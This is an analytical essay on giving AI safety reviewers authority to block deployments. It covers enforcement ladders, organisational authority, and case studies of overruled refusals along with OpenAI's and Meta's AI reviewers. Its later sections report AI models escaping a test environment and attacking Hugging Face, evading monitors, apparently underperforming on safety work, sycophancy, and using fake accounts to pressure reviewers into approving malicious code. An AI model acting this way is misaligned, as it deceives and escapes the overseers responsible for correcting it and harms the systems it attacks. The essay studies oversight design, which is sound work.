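# Giving AI Safety Reviewers Real Authority to Block Deployment

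## What separates a binding refusal from advice

An AI reviewer is an AI system that judges whether a proposed deployment is safe enough to go ahead. The deployment may be a model, a product feature, a code change or a single action by an AI agent, and it may take effect inside or outside a company. Companies already use AI reviewers for all four, but many of these reviewers can only comment. A reviewer has authority if its refusal stops the deployment until someone fixes the fault or a person with the right to overrule it decides to go ahead anyway.

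Suppose a retailer's support team plans to launch an assistant that can issue refunds. Two days before launch, an AI reviewer reads the code, permissions and test transcripts. It finds that a customer can put an instruction in an email that makes the assistant pay someone else's refund to the customer's own card. The reviewer returns a refusal with the relevant transcript attached. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on what rules, if any, the company has already set for refusals. If the refusal is only a comment on the launch ticket, the team can ship without answering it. If it appears as a warning with a "proceed anyway" button, the team lead can click the button. If only someone outside the team can override it, the lead has to persuade that person. If nobody can override it, the team has to fix the flaw before launching.

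### Four scales of decision

The same question comes up for things much smaller and much larger than a product feature like the refund assistant. The smallest is a single action by an AI agent, which is a language model that plans, acts and observes the result in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into actions and can hold approval checkpoints. OpenAI has put an AI reviewer at one such checkpoint. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which a coding agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 reach outside the agent's restricted workspace and go to the reviewer, which denies 7.

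The next larger decision is whether to accept a code change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) that scored 950 out of 1,000 in review, where 850 was enough to pass. For product features, *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The operator sets each quality measure to "observe", "review" or "block". The largest decision is whether to release a whole model. AI review has reached that scale too, and Anthropic has published an alignment assessment with a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment" (Claude is Anthropic's own model).

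Agent actions are far more numerous than model releases and happen much faster. Executives can argue for a week over a refused release, but nobody can do that for 720 agent actions, so the software that carries out the actions has to enforce refusals. For releases, much of the authority to refuse comes from rules about who may sign.

### The ladder of authority

Each ending to the refund story illustrates a level of reviewer authority. In an advisory review, the weakest level, the decision-maker may ignore the verdict without taking any further step. A soft block is a refusal that the person under review can dismiss alone, for instance by clicking past a warning. A hard block is a refusal that this person cannot dismiss alone. Going ahead requires an override, which is a decision to proceed despite the refusal, made by someone with that authority. The strongest level is a veto that nobody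 may override.

Deployment software already offers a version of this ladder. Sentinel, a tool from the infrastructure company HashiCorp, checks proposed changes against written policies. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* lists three settings: an advisory policy only produces a warning, a soft-mandatory policy must pass unless someone specifies an override, and a hard-mandatory policy must pass no matter what. According to HashiCorp's *Manage policies*, only users with a particular permission can override a soft-mandatory policy, so despite its name, the setting is a hard block for everyone else. If the team lead has that permission, it is a soft block. An administrator can get around even a hard-mandatory policy by removing it.

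HashiCorp keeps a policy's enforcement level separate from the policy itself, so an operator can make an advisory check mandatory without rewriting it. A reviewer's authority can therefore be designed separately from the quality of its judgement. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested the effect of changing only the reviewer's authority. A language model chose among seven options, with instructions to satisfy a protected constraint first and then minimise a total loss. A second call to the same model reviewed the choice, and Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under "broad override", the reviewer's recommendation replaced the original choice whenever software could parse it. Under an "evidence gate", it did so only if the reviewer's record correctly showed that the original choice broke the constraint and that the replacement did not.

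With each of the two models Ali tested, broad override replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one in 85 of 96 tasks. The evidence gate never did. As Ali points out, this was guaranteed, because the gate forbids changes to compliant choices, so the finding is the harm done by broad override. Where the first choice broke the constraint, the two rules found the best option equally often. In a second set of tasks, about portfolios of public projects, some first choices were permissible but not the best available, and there the gate lowered the rate of best outcomes by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other. Both were small open-weight models, far weaker than today's leading systems, and they could replace a decision, whereas a safety reviewer can usually only block one. The particular rates will not carry over, but the experiment does establish that the same reviews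 can help or harm depending on the rule that gives them force.

### Formal and real authority

A right to decide does not by itself give its holder control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this gap by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. The difference comes from information. In the model, a boss holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes projects, and each learns with some probability what the projects are worth. An informed boss picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

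Let B be the value to the boss of her favourite project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected benefit, before she pays for her own investigation, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the boss is a head of product and the subordinate is an AI reviewer, with 100 launches in a quarter. The head has time to look closely at 10 of them, so E = 0.1. The reviewer reads everything and reaches a well-founded view nine times in ten, so e = 0.9. Let α be 0.8. The head decides 10 launches from their own knowledge. The reviewer's advice determines another 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, even though the reviewer has no right to decide any of them. In the remaining 9, nobody knows enough to proceed.

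An adviser whose influence depends on the head's inattention will lose it on the launches with the most money behind them. The head gains (1 − αe)B by investigating a launch herself instead of following the advice, which with these numbers is 0.28B. That is too little to justify an afternoon's work on a routine launch, but enough on a flagship launch with a B fifty times larger. She therefore investigates the flagship launch, and overrules the reviewer where their aims differ. Aghion and Tirole show more generally that a boss supervises more closely when her stake is higher and when her interests and the subordinate's agree less.

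The model is about choosing among projects rather than stopping one. In the model, an informed boss also knows the true payoffs, whereas a head of product under deadline may only believe she does. If anything, this second difference makes the conclusion worse for safety.

The same reasoning can also apply to a reviewer that has the right to block. Suppose it can open the code and test logs for 10 launches in 100 and sees only the team's summary of the other 90. The team knows more about those 90, so its account will determine most of the verdicts. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for the similar case in which a human reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. A high approval rate cannot reveal whether this has happened because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out,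 a reviewer may let nearly everything through unchanged either because the work is good or because the review is a formality.

Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when it is more urgent. They also suggest, without modeling it formally, that a subordinate whose project the boss would dislike may gain by proposing it late, although the lateness could arouse suspicion. An AI reviewer can read quickly enough to make this tactic less effective, but the people who have to act on its refusal late at night can't read that fast.

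### Conditions for a refusal to bind

The reviewer must first see the evidence itself, not just the team's description of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase, and asked whether the draft of its own Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes the model returned a review that called the section largely faithful but made three criticisms, including that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, printed them, and published the report anyway. The model had unusually good access but no power to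 hold anything back, so its review was advisory. When evidence is missing, *AGO AI Quality Gate* sensibly allows a result of "not evaluable" or "manual review", but never a pass.

A refusal must also halt the release by default. According to Jarmak, an advisory review can record a rejection while the action remains possible, whereas an effective gate changes what can happen next. A gate can easily become advisory by accident. Jarmak had installed a check that required a reproducible failure before anyone could change the code, but when a program it relied on was missing, the check silently stopped enforcing anything. By contrast, in HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies*, a policy that the software cannot evaluate counts as "errored", and no user can override it, even at the soft-mandatory level. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for controlling high-impact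 AI systems, likewise keeps a release offline if any of its admission checks fails.

Even when enforcement is intact, a scoring system can undo a halt by averaging a safety failure with better scores. A release with nine scores of 95 and a safety score of 20 still averages 87.5. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) therefore adds hard-block rules to its readiness score, so a critical safety failure prevents a positive verdict whatever the average.

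Next, the person whose release the reviewer refused must not be able to lift the refusal alone. The main worry is people who override a safeguard in good faith because it slows their work. Before OpenAI introduced its AI reviewer, users of the coding agent had to approve risky commands themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in response to the interruptions, some users switched the restrictions off, a sizable minority set a standing permission for every command beginning with the word "python", and others approved commands they did not fully understand. These users wanted the work done and had the power to approve it themselves, and a product team with a launch date is in the same position.

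Overriding a refusal should be burdensome and leave a record. Aghion and Tirole analyse a boss who delegates a decision but can take it back at some loss to herself. She does so only when the gain outweighs that loss, so she lets small disagreements go. The same arrangement can protect a reviewer. If an override requires a signed justification to a senior officer, hardly anyone will seek one to save two days, but a company in a real emergency still can. However, this burden deters overrides only when the company has little to gain from shipping, and a dangerous launch may be worth a great deal to it. The record therefore matters as much as the burden. Jarmak recommends recording who is accountable for the exception, why they made it, its scope, what they knew at the time and what must happen afterwards. Jarmak also warns that a gate becomes optional under pressure if its exceptions go unrecorded.

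The last condition, that nobody may replace or rewrite the reviewer because it refused, matters more for an AI reviewer than for a human one. Dismissing a human inspector is slow and conspicuous, while a team can rerun a model, reword its instructions or swap it for a more lenient one in minutes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes an unsafe release one time in ten. If the team may submit it six times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. Real attempts are not independent, which may lower the figure, but a team that rewrites its submission each time is in effect searching for wording that passes. The pull request that Jarmak describes was on its sixth review attempt. The team may well have spent the first five rounds making honest repairs, but we can't tell from the attempt count and the score. OpenAI's system stops the agent's run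 after repeated denials, partly to discourage attempts to game the reviewer. *SAGE* has independent security and safety approvers sign one exact package, including the evaluator versions, and requires new evaluation and new signatures after any material change to it.

The opposite danger is that people may obey a gate without checking its verdicts, and this danger grows as the gate gets harder to pass. In a further test, Ali let the reviewer explicitly choose to retain, replace or escalate a decision. One model replaced all 48 correct decisions, three times with an option that broke the protected constraint. The other retained every correct decision, but also 19 of 48 decisions that broke the constraint. An organisation that obeyed the reviewer would have lost good decisions with the first model and let bad ones through with the second. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated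 verdict without checking it, makes such obedience likely. Trębacz and colleagues found in adversarial testing that OpenAI's reviewer could be misled into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. In the refund case, a wrong refusal delays the retailer's launch and probably causes an argument. A wrong approval that everyone trusts is harder to notice, because the engineer who might have read the transcripts on Wednesday has less reason to read them.

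## How safety reviewers have been overruled

AI reviewers have had the power to block releases for only a short time, so most evidence about overruled refusals comes from human reviewers. Investigators and reporters have documented a few cases well enough to show who reversed the refusal and how. In these cases, someone persuaded the reviewers' superiors to withdraw the refusal, changed the document that contained it, or relied on the fact that it had never been binding. People also sometimes just dismiss a warning, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 by clicking past a long list of pop-ups.

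### Challenger: proving the launch unsafe

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against burning gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold and takes longer to fill a gap. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past a primary seal. The engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F in the morning and recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F.

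A presidential commission under William Rogers reconstructed the evening from sworn testimony and published its report in June 1986. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, and Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so in practice Thiokol's refusal blocked the launch unless Thiokol withdrew it.

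Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching but did not persuade them. The most senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers made the decision without the engineers, returned to the call and recommended a launch.

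Boisjoly and Lund both told the commission that the burden of proof had been reversed that night. Thiokol had to show that its hardware would fail, whereas a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Nobody could prove it would fail with data from so few cold flights, and the engineers' case was weakened by a flight at 75°F on which gas had also got past a seal.

The engineers could have made a stronger argument. They had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, whereas the commission also counted flights without damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had shown heat damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because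 the dividing line was chosen afterwards. Because the burden of proof had been reversed, gaps in the engineers' case that would normally have been a reason to wait became a reason to fly.

NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Joseph Kilminster, one of the four managers, signed a one-page document recommending launch. It repeated the engineers' finding that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, but called the temperature data inconclusive. It did not mention that the engineers still objected. The officials above Marshall who made the final decision never heard about the objection, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. A seal in the right-hand booster failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

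The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers broke no rules and that both organisations had come to accept seal damage as normal over several years. I don't think people designing a review need to choose between these explanations, because in both the decisive step was a private meeting where managers replaced the reviewers' verdict with their own and sent it out under the company's name. Even if nobody is allowed to override an AI reviewer, a team could do the same thing if its manager can edit the verdict or rerun the review with an instruction to consider the schedule.

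### An advisory vote on aducanumab

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult drug applications, but their votes are only advice, so the agency can overrule them without changing their minds. Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the company Biogen, removes deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen ran two identical large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

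In November 2020 the FDA put four questions to an eleven-member committee:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller early study support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
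| Is it reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence, given the other results? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA's own staff disagreed. Its clinical reviewers were favourable, but its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, found no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease, and the Office of Biostatistics opposed approval. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, with the support of Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of its drug centre. It used accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid, which the drug reduced. The committee had rejected the evidence that patients did better, and the FDA had not asked it whether the reduction in amyloid could justify approval instead. Three committee members resigned.

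In December 2022, two committees of the House of Representatives published a staff investigation that called the process irregular. Among other things, FDA staff had worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisers. By then the drug had largely failed commercially. Biogen had launched it at $56,000 a year, European regulators had declined to recommend it, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would pay for it only in clinical trials. About a third of patients on the high dose in the main trials had developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the trial meant to confirm its benefit, citing its priorities rather than any concern about safety or efficacy.

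That trial can no longer show whether the committee was right. A related antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, so the FDA had some basis for relying on amyloid. Even so, the agency responded to the committee's refusal by judging the drug by a different standard. A product team can do the same to an AI safety reviewer by relabelling a refused launch as a pilot, which may fall under a weaker standard.

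### The Bard risk assessment

In April 2023, The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public that March. They believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, and they recommended against release in their risk assessment. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. No official inquiry has examined the case, and the main accounts come from newspapers citing unnamed sources.

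Gennai gave the newspaper a different account. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks and harms to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

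The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gennai could have lengthened the list of harms and still removed the recommendation against launching. If so, the leaders who made the decision learned more about the risks but less about what the reviewers had concluded from them. Comparing the original with the final version would settle most of this, but Google has published neither. Bard's release did not lead to a disaster on the scale of Challenger, so the case is weak evidence that the reviewers were right. It is better evidence that anyone allowed to revise a reviewer's report before the decision-maker sees it can turn a refusal into a list of considerations.

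### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is unusually frank about reservations that stopped short of a refusal to release it. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

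Before its release, OpenAI's update did well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new model while others keep the old one. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the testers had no data to weigh against the favourable results. The company considered holding the update back over their concerns, but launched it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

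The good A/B results were weak evidence about whether the update was sycophantic, because people tend to like flattery. Testers' unease could be stronger evidence, even though it was less precise. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had thought there was a 30 percent chance that the update was sycophantic. If sycophantic and sound models would each do well in the A/B test 90 percent of the time, a good result leaves the estimate at 30 percent. But if testers would feel uneasy about 60 percent of sycophantic models and only 20 percent of sound ones, their unease triples the odds, from 3:7 to 9:7, and raises the estimate to 56 percent.

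OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking one. It also promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests looked good, to include sycophancy in its evaluations and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes addressed the right mistake, but they did not let the testers block a launch themselves, so someone at OpenAI still had to decide how much weight to give their unease. When an AI reviewer explains its refusal in prose, its objection will often be weighed against good metrics in the same way.

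### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

These cases are a poor sample of overruled refusals, because investigators and newspapers rarely examine a decision to overrule a reviewer when no harm follows. The FDA's committees offer a better sample, since the agency holds most of their votes in public whatever happens to the drug.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 in a study published in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2019. They found that the FDA disagreed with 22 percent of the committees' recommendations, and that in about three quarters of the disagreements the agency was the stricter party. Aducanumab was therefore unusual in its direction. A later study by Daval and colleagues, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023, covered drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88 percent of votes. For new drugs, approval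 followed 97 percent of favourable votes, but refusal followed only 67 percent of unfavourable ones. (One of its authors, Aaron Kesselheim, had resigned from the committee over aducanumab.)

The studies seem to disagree on whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers. They cover different sets of decisions, and timing may explain part of the gap. If the FDA rejects a drug after a favourable vote and approves it two years later, the case counts as disagreement in a study of first decisions but as agreement in a study of eventual outcomes. An approval after an unfavourable vote may also rest on data that the committee never saw. Still, if even the FDA, whose purpose is to be careful, overrules about one in three advisory votes against new drugs, a company with a product to sell should not expect its own advisory reviews to be overruled less often.

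Agreement rates can also miss a reversal. In March 2022 an FDA committee voted 6 to 4 that the evidence did not show that AMX0035, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was effective. The agency reconvened the committee that September to consider further analyses, and it voted 7 to 2 in favour. The FDA approved the drug, a larger trial later failed, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2024. A comparison of the final vote with the final decision would count this case as agreement. The FDA also chooses whether to consult a committee, and Daval and colleagues found that the number of meetings fell by more than half between 2012 and 2021.

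In June 2006, under procedures NASA had reformed after losing the shuttle Columbia, its chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam breaking off the fuel tank could damage it. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. Both objectors accepted that the risk was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. That does not prove Griffin right, since a flight with a 1 percent chance of disaster returns safely 99 times in 100. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, everyone involved knew who had objected, who had overruled them and why.

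### Astra and GPT-6.1: refusals that held

OpenAI held back two versions of its flagship model in 2026, the first of which was Astra, with money and reputation at stake both times. The company's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August, from internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to expand testing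 and security before any release.

The "cannot rule out" standard is the reverse of the one that Thiokol's engineers faced. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied the same principle to its monitoring of training and testing. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

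The rule came only after OpenAI disclosed in July that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that OpenAI's staff learned of the models' second breakout only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which the framework required a halt to further development. OpenAI did not directly answer the question of whether they had.

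The threshold's wording was open to interpretation. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which the Hugging Face attack may not have demonstrated. OpenAI had also relied on the framework's wording in February, when critics said it had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that interprets its own blocking rule can avoid a refusal without overruling anyone. It can also change the rule. Axios reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer while others continued could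 make the world less safe.

OpenAI lifted its hold on Astra within a month. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company confirmed that the model was Critical and judged that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Its main evidence about the model's behavior came from its own tests. In one, which tempted models to attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. The US government had also reviewed the model, but Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes that process as voluntary.

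OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quoted someone who worked on monitoring at OpenAI as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety work it disliked. Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding conflicts with the reassuring results of OpenAI's own tests, though it is harder to interpret because the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation.

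By then OpenAI had stopped a second version, confirming on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also been more deceptive in internal tests. The improvement in one quality did not offset a failure in another, as it might have under an averaged score.

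The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's developer conference, and Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But days earlier, OpenAI had halted training for the second time in three months because its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. With that story in the news, it would have been hard to defend launching a model that had failed tests of staying within its authorisation, and OpenAI might have decided differently without it.

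It is less clear who stopped GPT-6.1 than why. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained it publicly, but neither identifies who made the final decision or whether anyone had argued for launching. OpenAI's posts about Astra do not name a decision-maker either. The company clearly refused to release a model, but it is unclear whether its reviewers could have blocked the release if an executive had wanted to ship. The following month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons the researchers dispute.

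These cases also do not settle whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to block a launch on judgement alone. GPT-4o's testers had only an impression, without measurements to support it, while the 2026 evaluations of GPT-6.1 gave the company grounds to stop. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the GPT-6.1 decision but asked for a way to determine how such decisions were made, and for independent oversight of them. Jackson went further, arguing that governments, not companies, should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

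AI systems have also begun trying to influence their reviewers directly. In the British institute's simulations, Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in an earlier test by the institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used online profiles it had created to press a human software developer to approve the code, but the developer did not.

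## Choosing which deployment decisions an AI reviewer may block

People at OpenAI decided to hold back Astra and GPT-6.1. AI reviewers that can block something on their own mostly handle much smaller decisions, such as single commands and code changes. For product features and model releases, AI reviewers mainly advise or clear routine cases without human review.

### Agent actions

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, decides whether the coding agent Codex may act outside its workspace, or sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Codex may read files, edit one directory and run local commands without asking. When it requests an action outside, such as fetching a web page, a second Codex agent judges the request by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues separated the two roles because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure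 to treat the boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaked data, exposed passwords, deletions and weakened security settings. It will approve a somewhat risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

OpenAI's snapshot included 7 denials, each with a reason. In 4 cases Codex used the reason to find a safer way to continue, and in the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. A user approving by hand would have faced 720 interruptions, so a block here causes very little disruption. It takes some seconds of computing, and fewer than one in 200 requests leads to a question to a person. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer caught between 90 and 99 percent of dangerous actions, depending on the kind of threat. By the end of April, most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, ran in this review mode.

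The agent cannot dismiss a denial from Auto-review, but Auto-review has no authority inside the sandbox and never sees what happens there. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

### Code changes

OpenAI also runs an automated security review on every engineer's pull request, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), which summarises a September report by Amanda Caswell for The New Stack. The review can block the merge, the step that adds a change to the shared codebase, without human involvement. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, described the same rule on the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer. According to *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙's Chinese account of the interview, Sottiaux called OpenAI's models superhuman at reviewing code for correctness and security. He wants engineers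 to spend the time saved discussing what a change is for, preferably before anyone writes it.

Neither account identifies who can lift a block or gives the number of blocks and how many were mistaken. Sottiaux also leads the product line that includes OpenAI's review tools, so "superhuman" needs figures to support it. OpenAI's own staff have been more guarded. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the company's earlier review system, which covered all internal pull requests, Trębacz reported that 80 percent of engineers' reactions to the system were positive. Trębacz also said that developers might rely on it too much and that models might learn to game it.

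*OpenAI open sources Codex Security CLI for the merge path* reports OpenAI's warning that two AI scans with the same settings can give different results, and that a problem missing from a later scan may still be there. This is a nuisance when the reviewer only gives advice, but when the reviewer can block a change, it makes the block easier to get around by resubmitting. Ashley, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks the tool should have to earn the authority to block merges.

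GitHub has so far kept its AI security findings advisory. They cover programming languages that its older, rule-based scanner cannot read, and GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* describes them as informational and unable to block a merge. Smith (2026) noted in *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can't Cover* that this was still true in October 2026.

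Yet a month earlier GitHub had given its assistant, Copilot, the opposite power, to approve changes. Many projects require one or more approvals before a merge, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count as one of them. The setting is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) suggests letting Copilot approve changes to documentation and test data while people approve changes to authentication and payments. *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* (Razzaq, 2026) reported that Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship, whose three agents review, fix and approve pull requests.

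### Meta's RADAR and its flattering comparison

The largest published record of an AI reviewer approving code comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system the company built because AI tools were producing code faster than people could review it. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and the average human-submitted change doubled in length.

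RADAR is a series of filters. The first are fixed rules that exclude, for example, open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident. For code written by people, only the safest 5 percent qualify by default. For code written by AI, the limit is the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if the change comes from a set of instructions with a good record. A language model then reads the change and accepts it only if it finds nothing but safe kinds of edit and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or more. Changes that pass every filter can be merged without human review, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

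By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

The filters pick the safest changes before the language model reads anything, so those ratios don't measure the reviewer's effect alone. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged tenth then has an incident rate of 0.6/0.1 = 6 times the average, and the rest have 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times the average. That gap of more than thirteenfold would exist even if every change got the same review. RADAR's limits are mostly much stricter than the one in this example, so selection could explain most of the fiftyfold gap, and conceivably all of it.

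Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that experts examined the incidents individually. Their loosely worded finding appears to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, which is better evidence for RADAR than the ratios are. Meta could settle the matter by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers anyway and comparing the results. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a company can let an AI approve a carefully chosen class of changes in large numbers without a visible rise in incidents.

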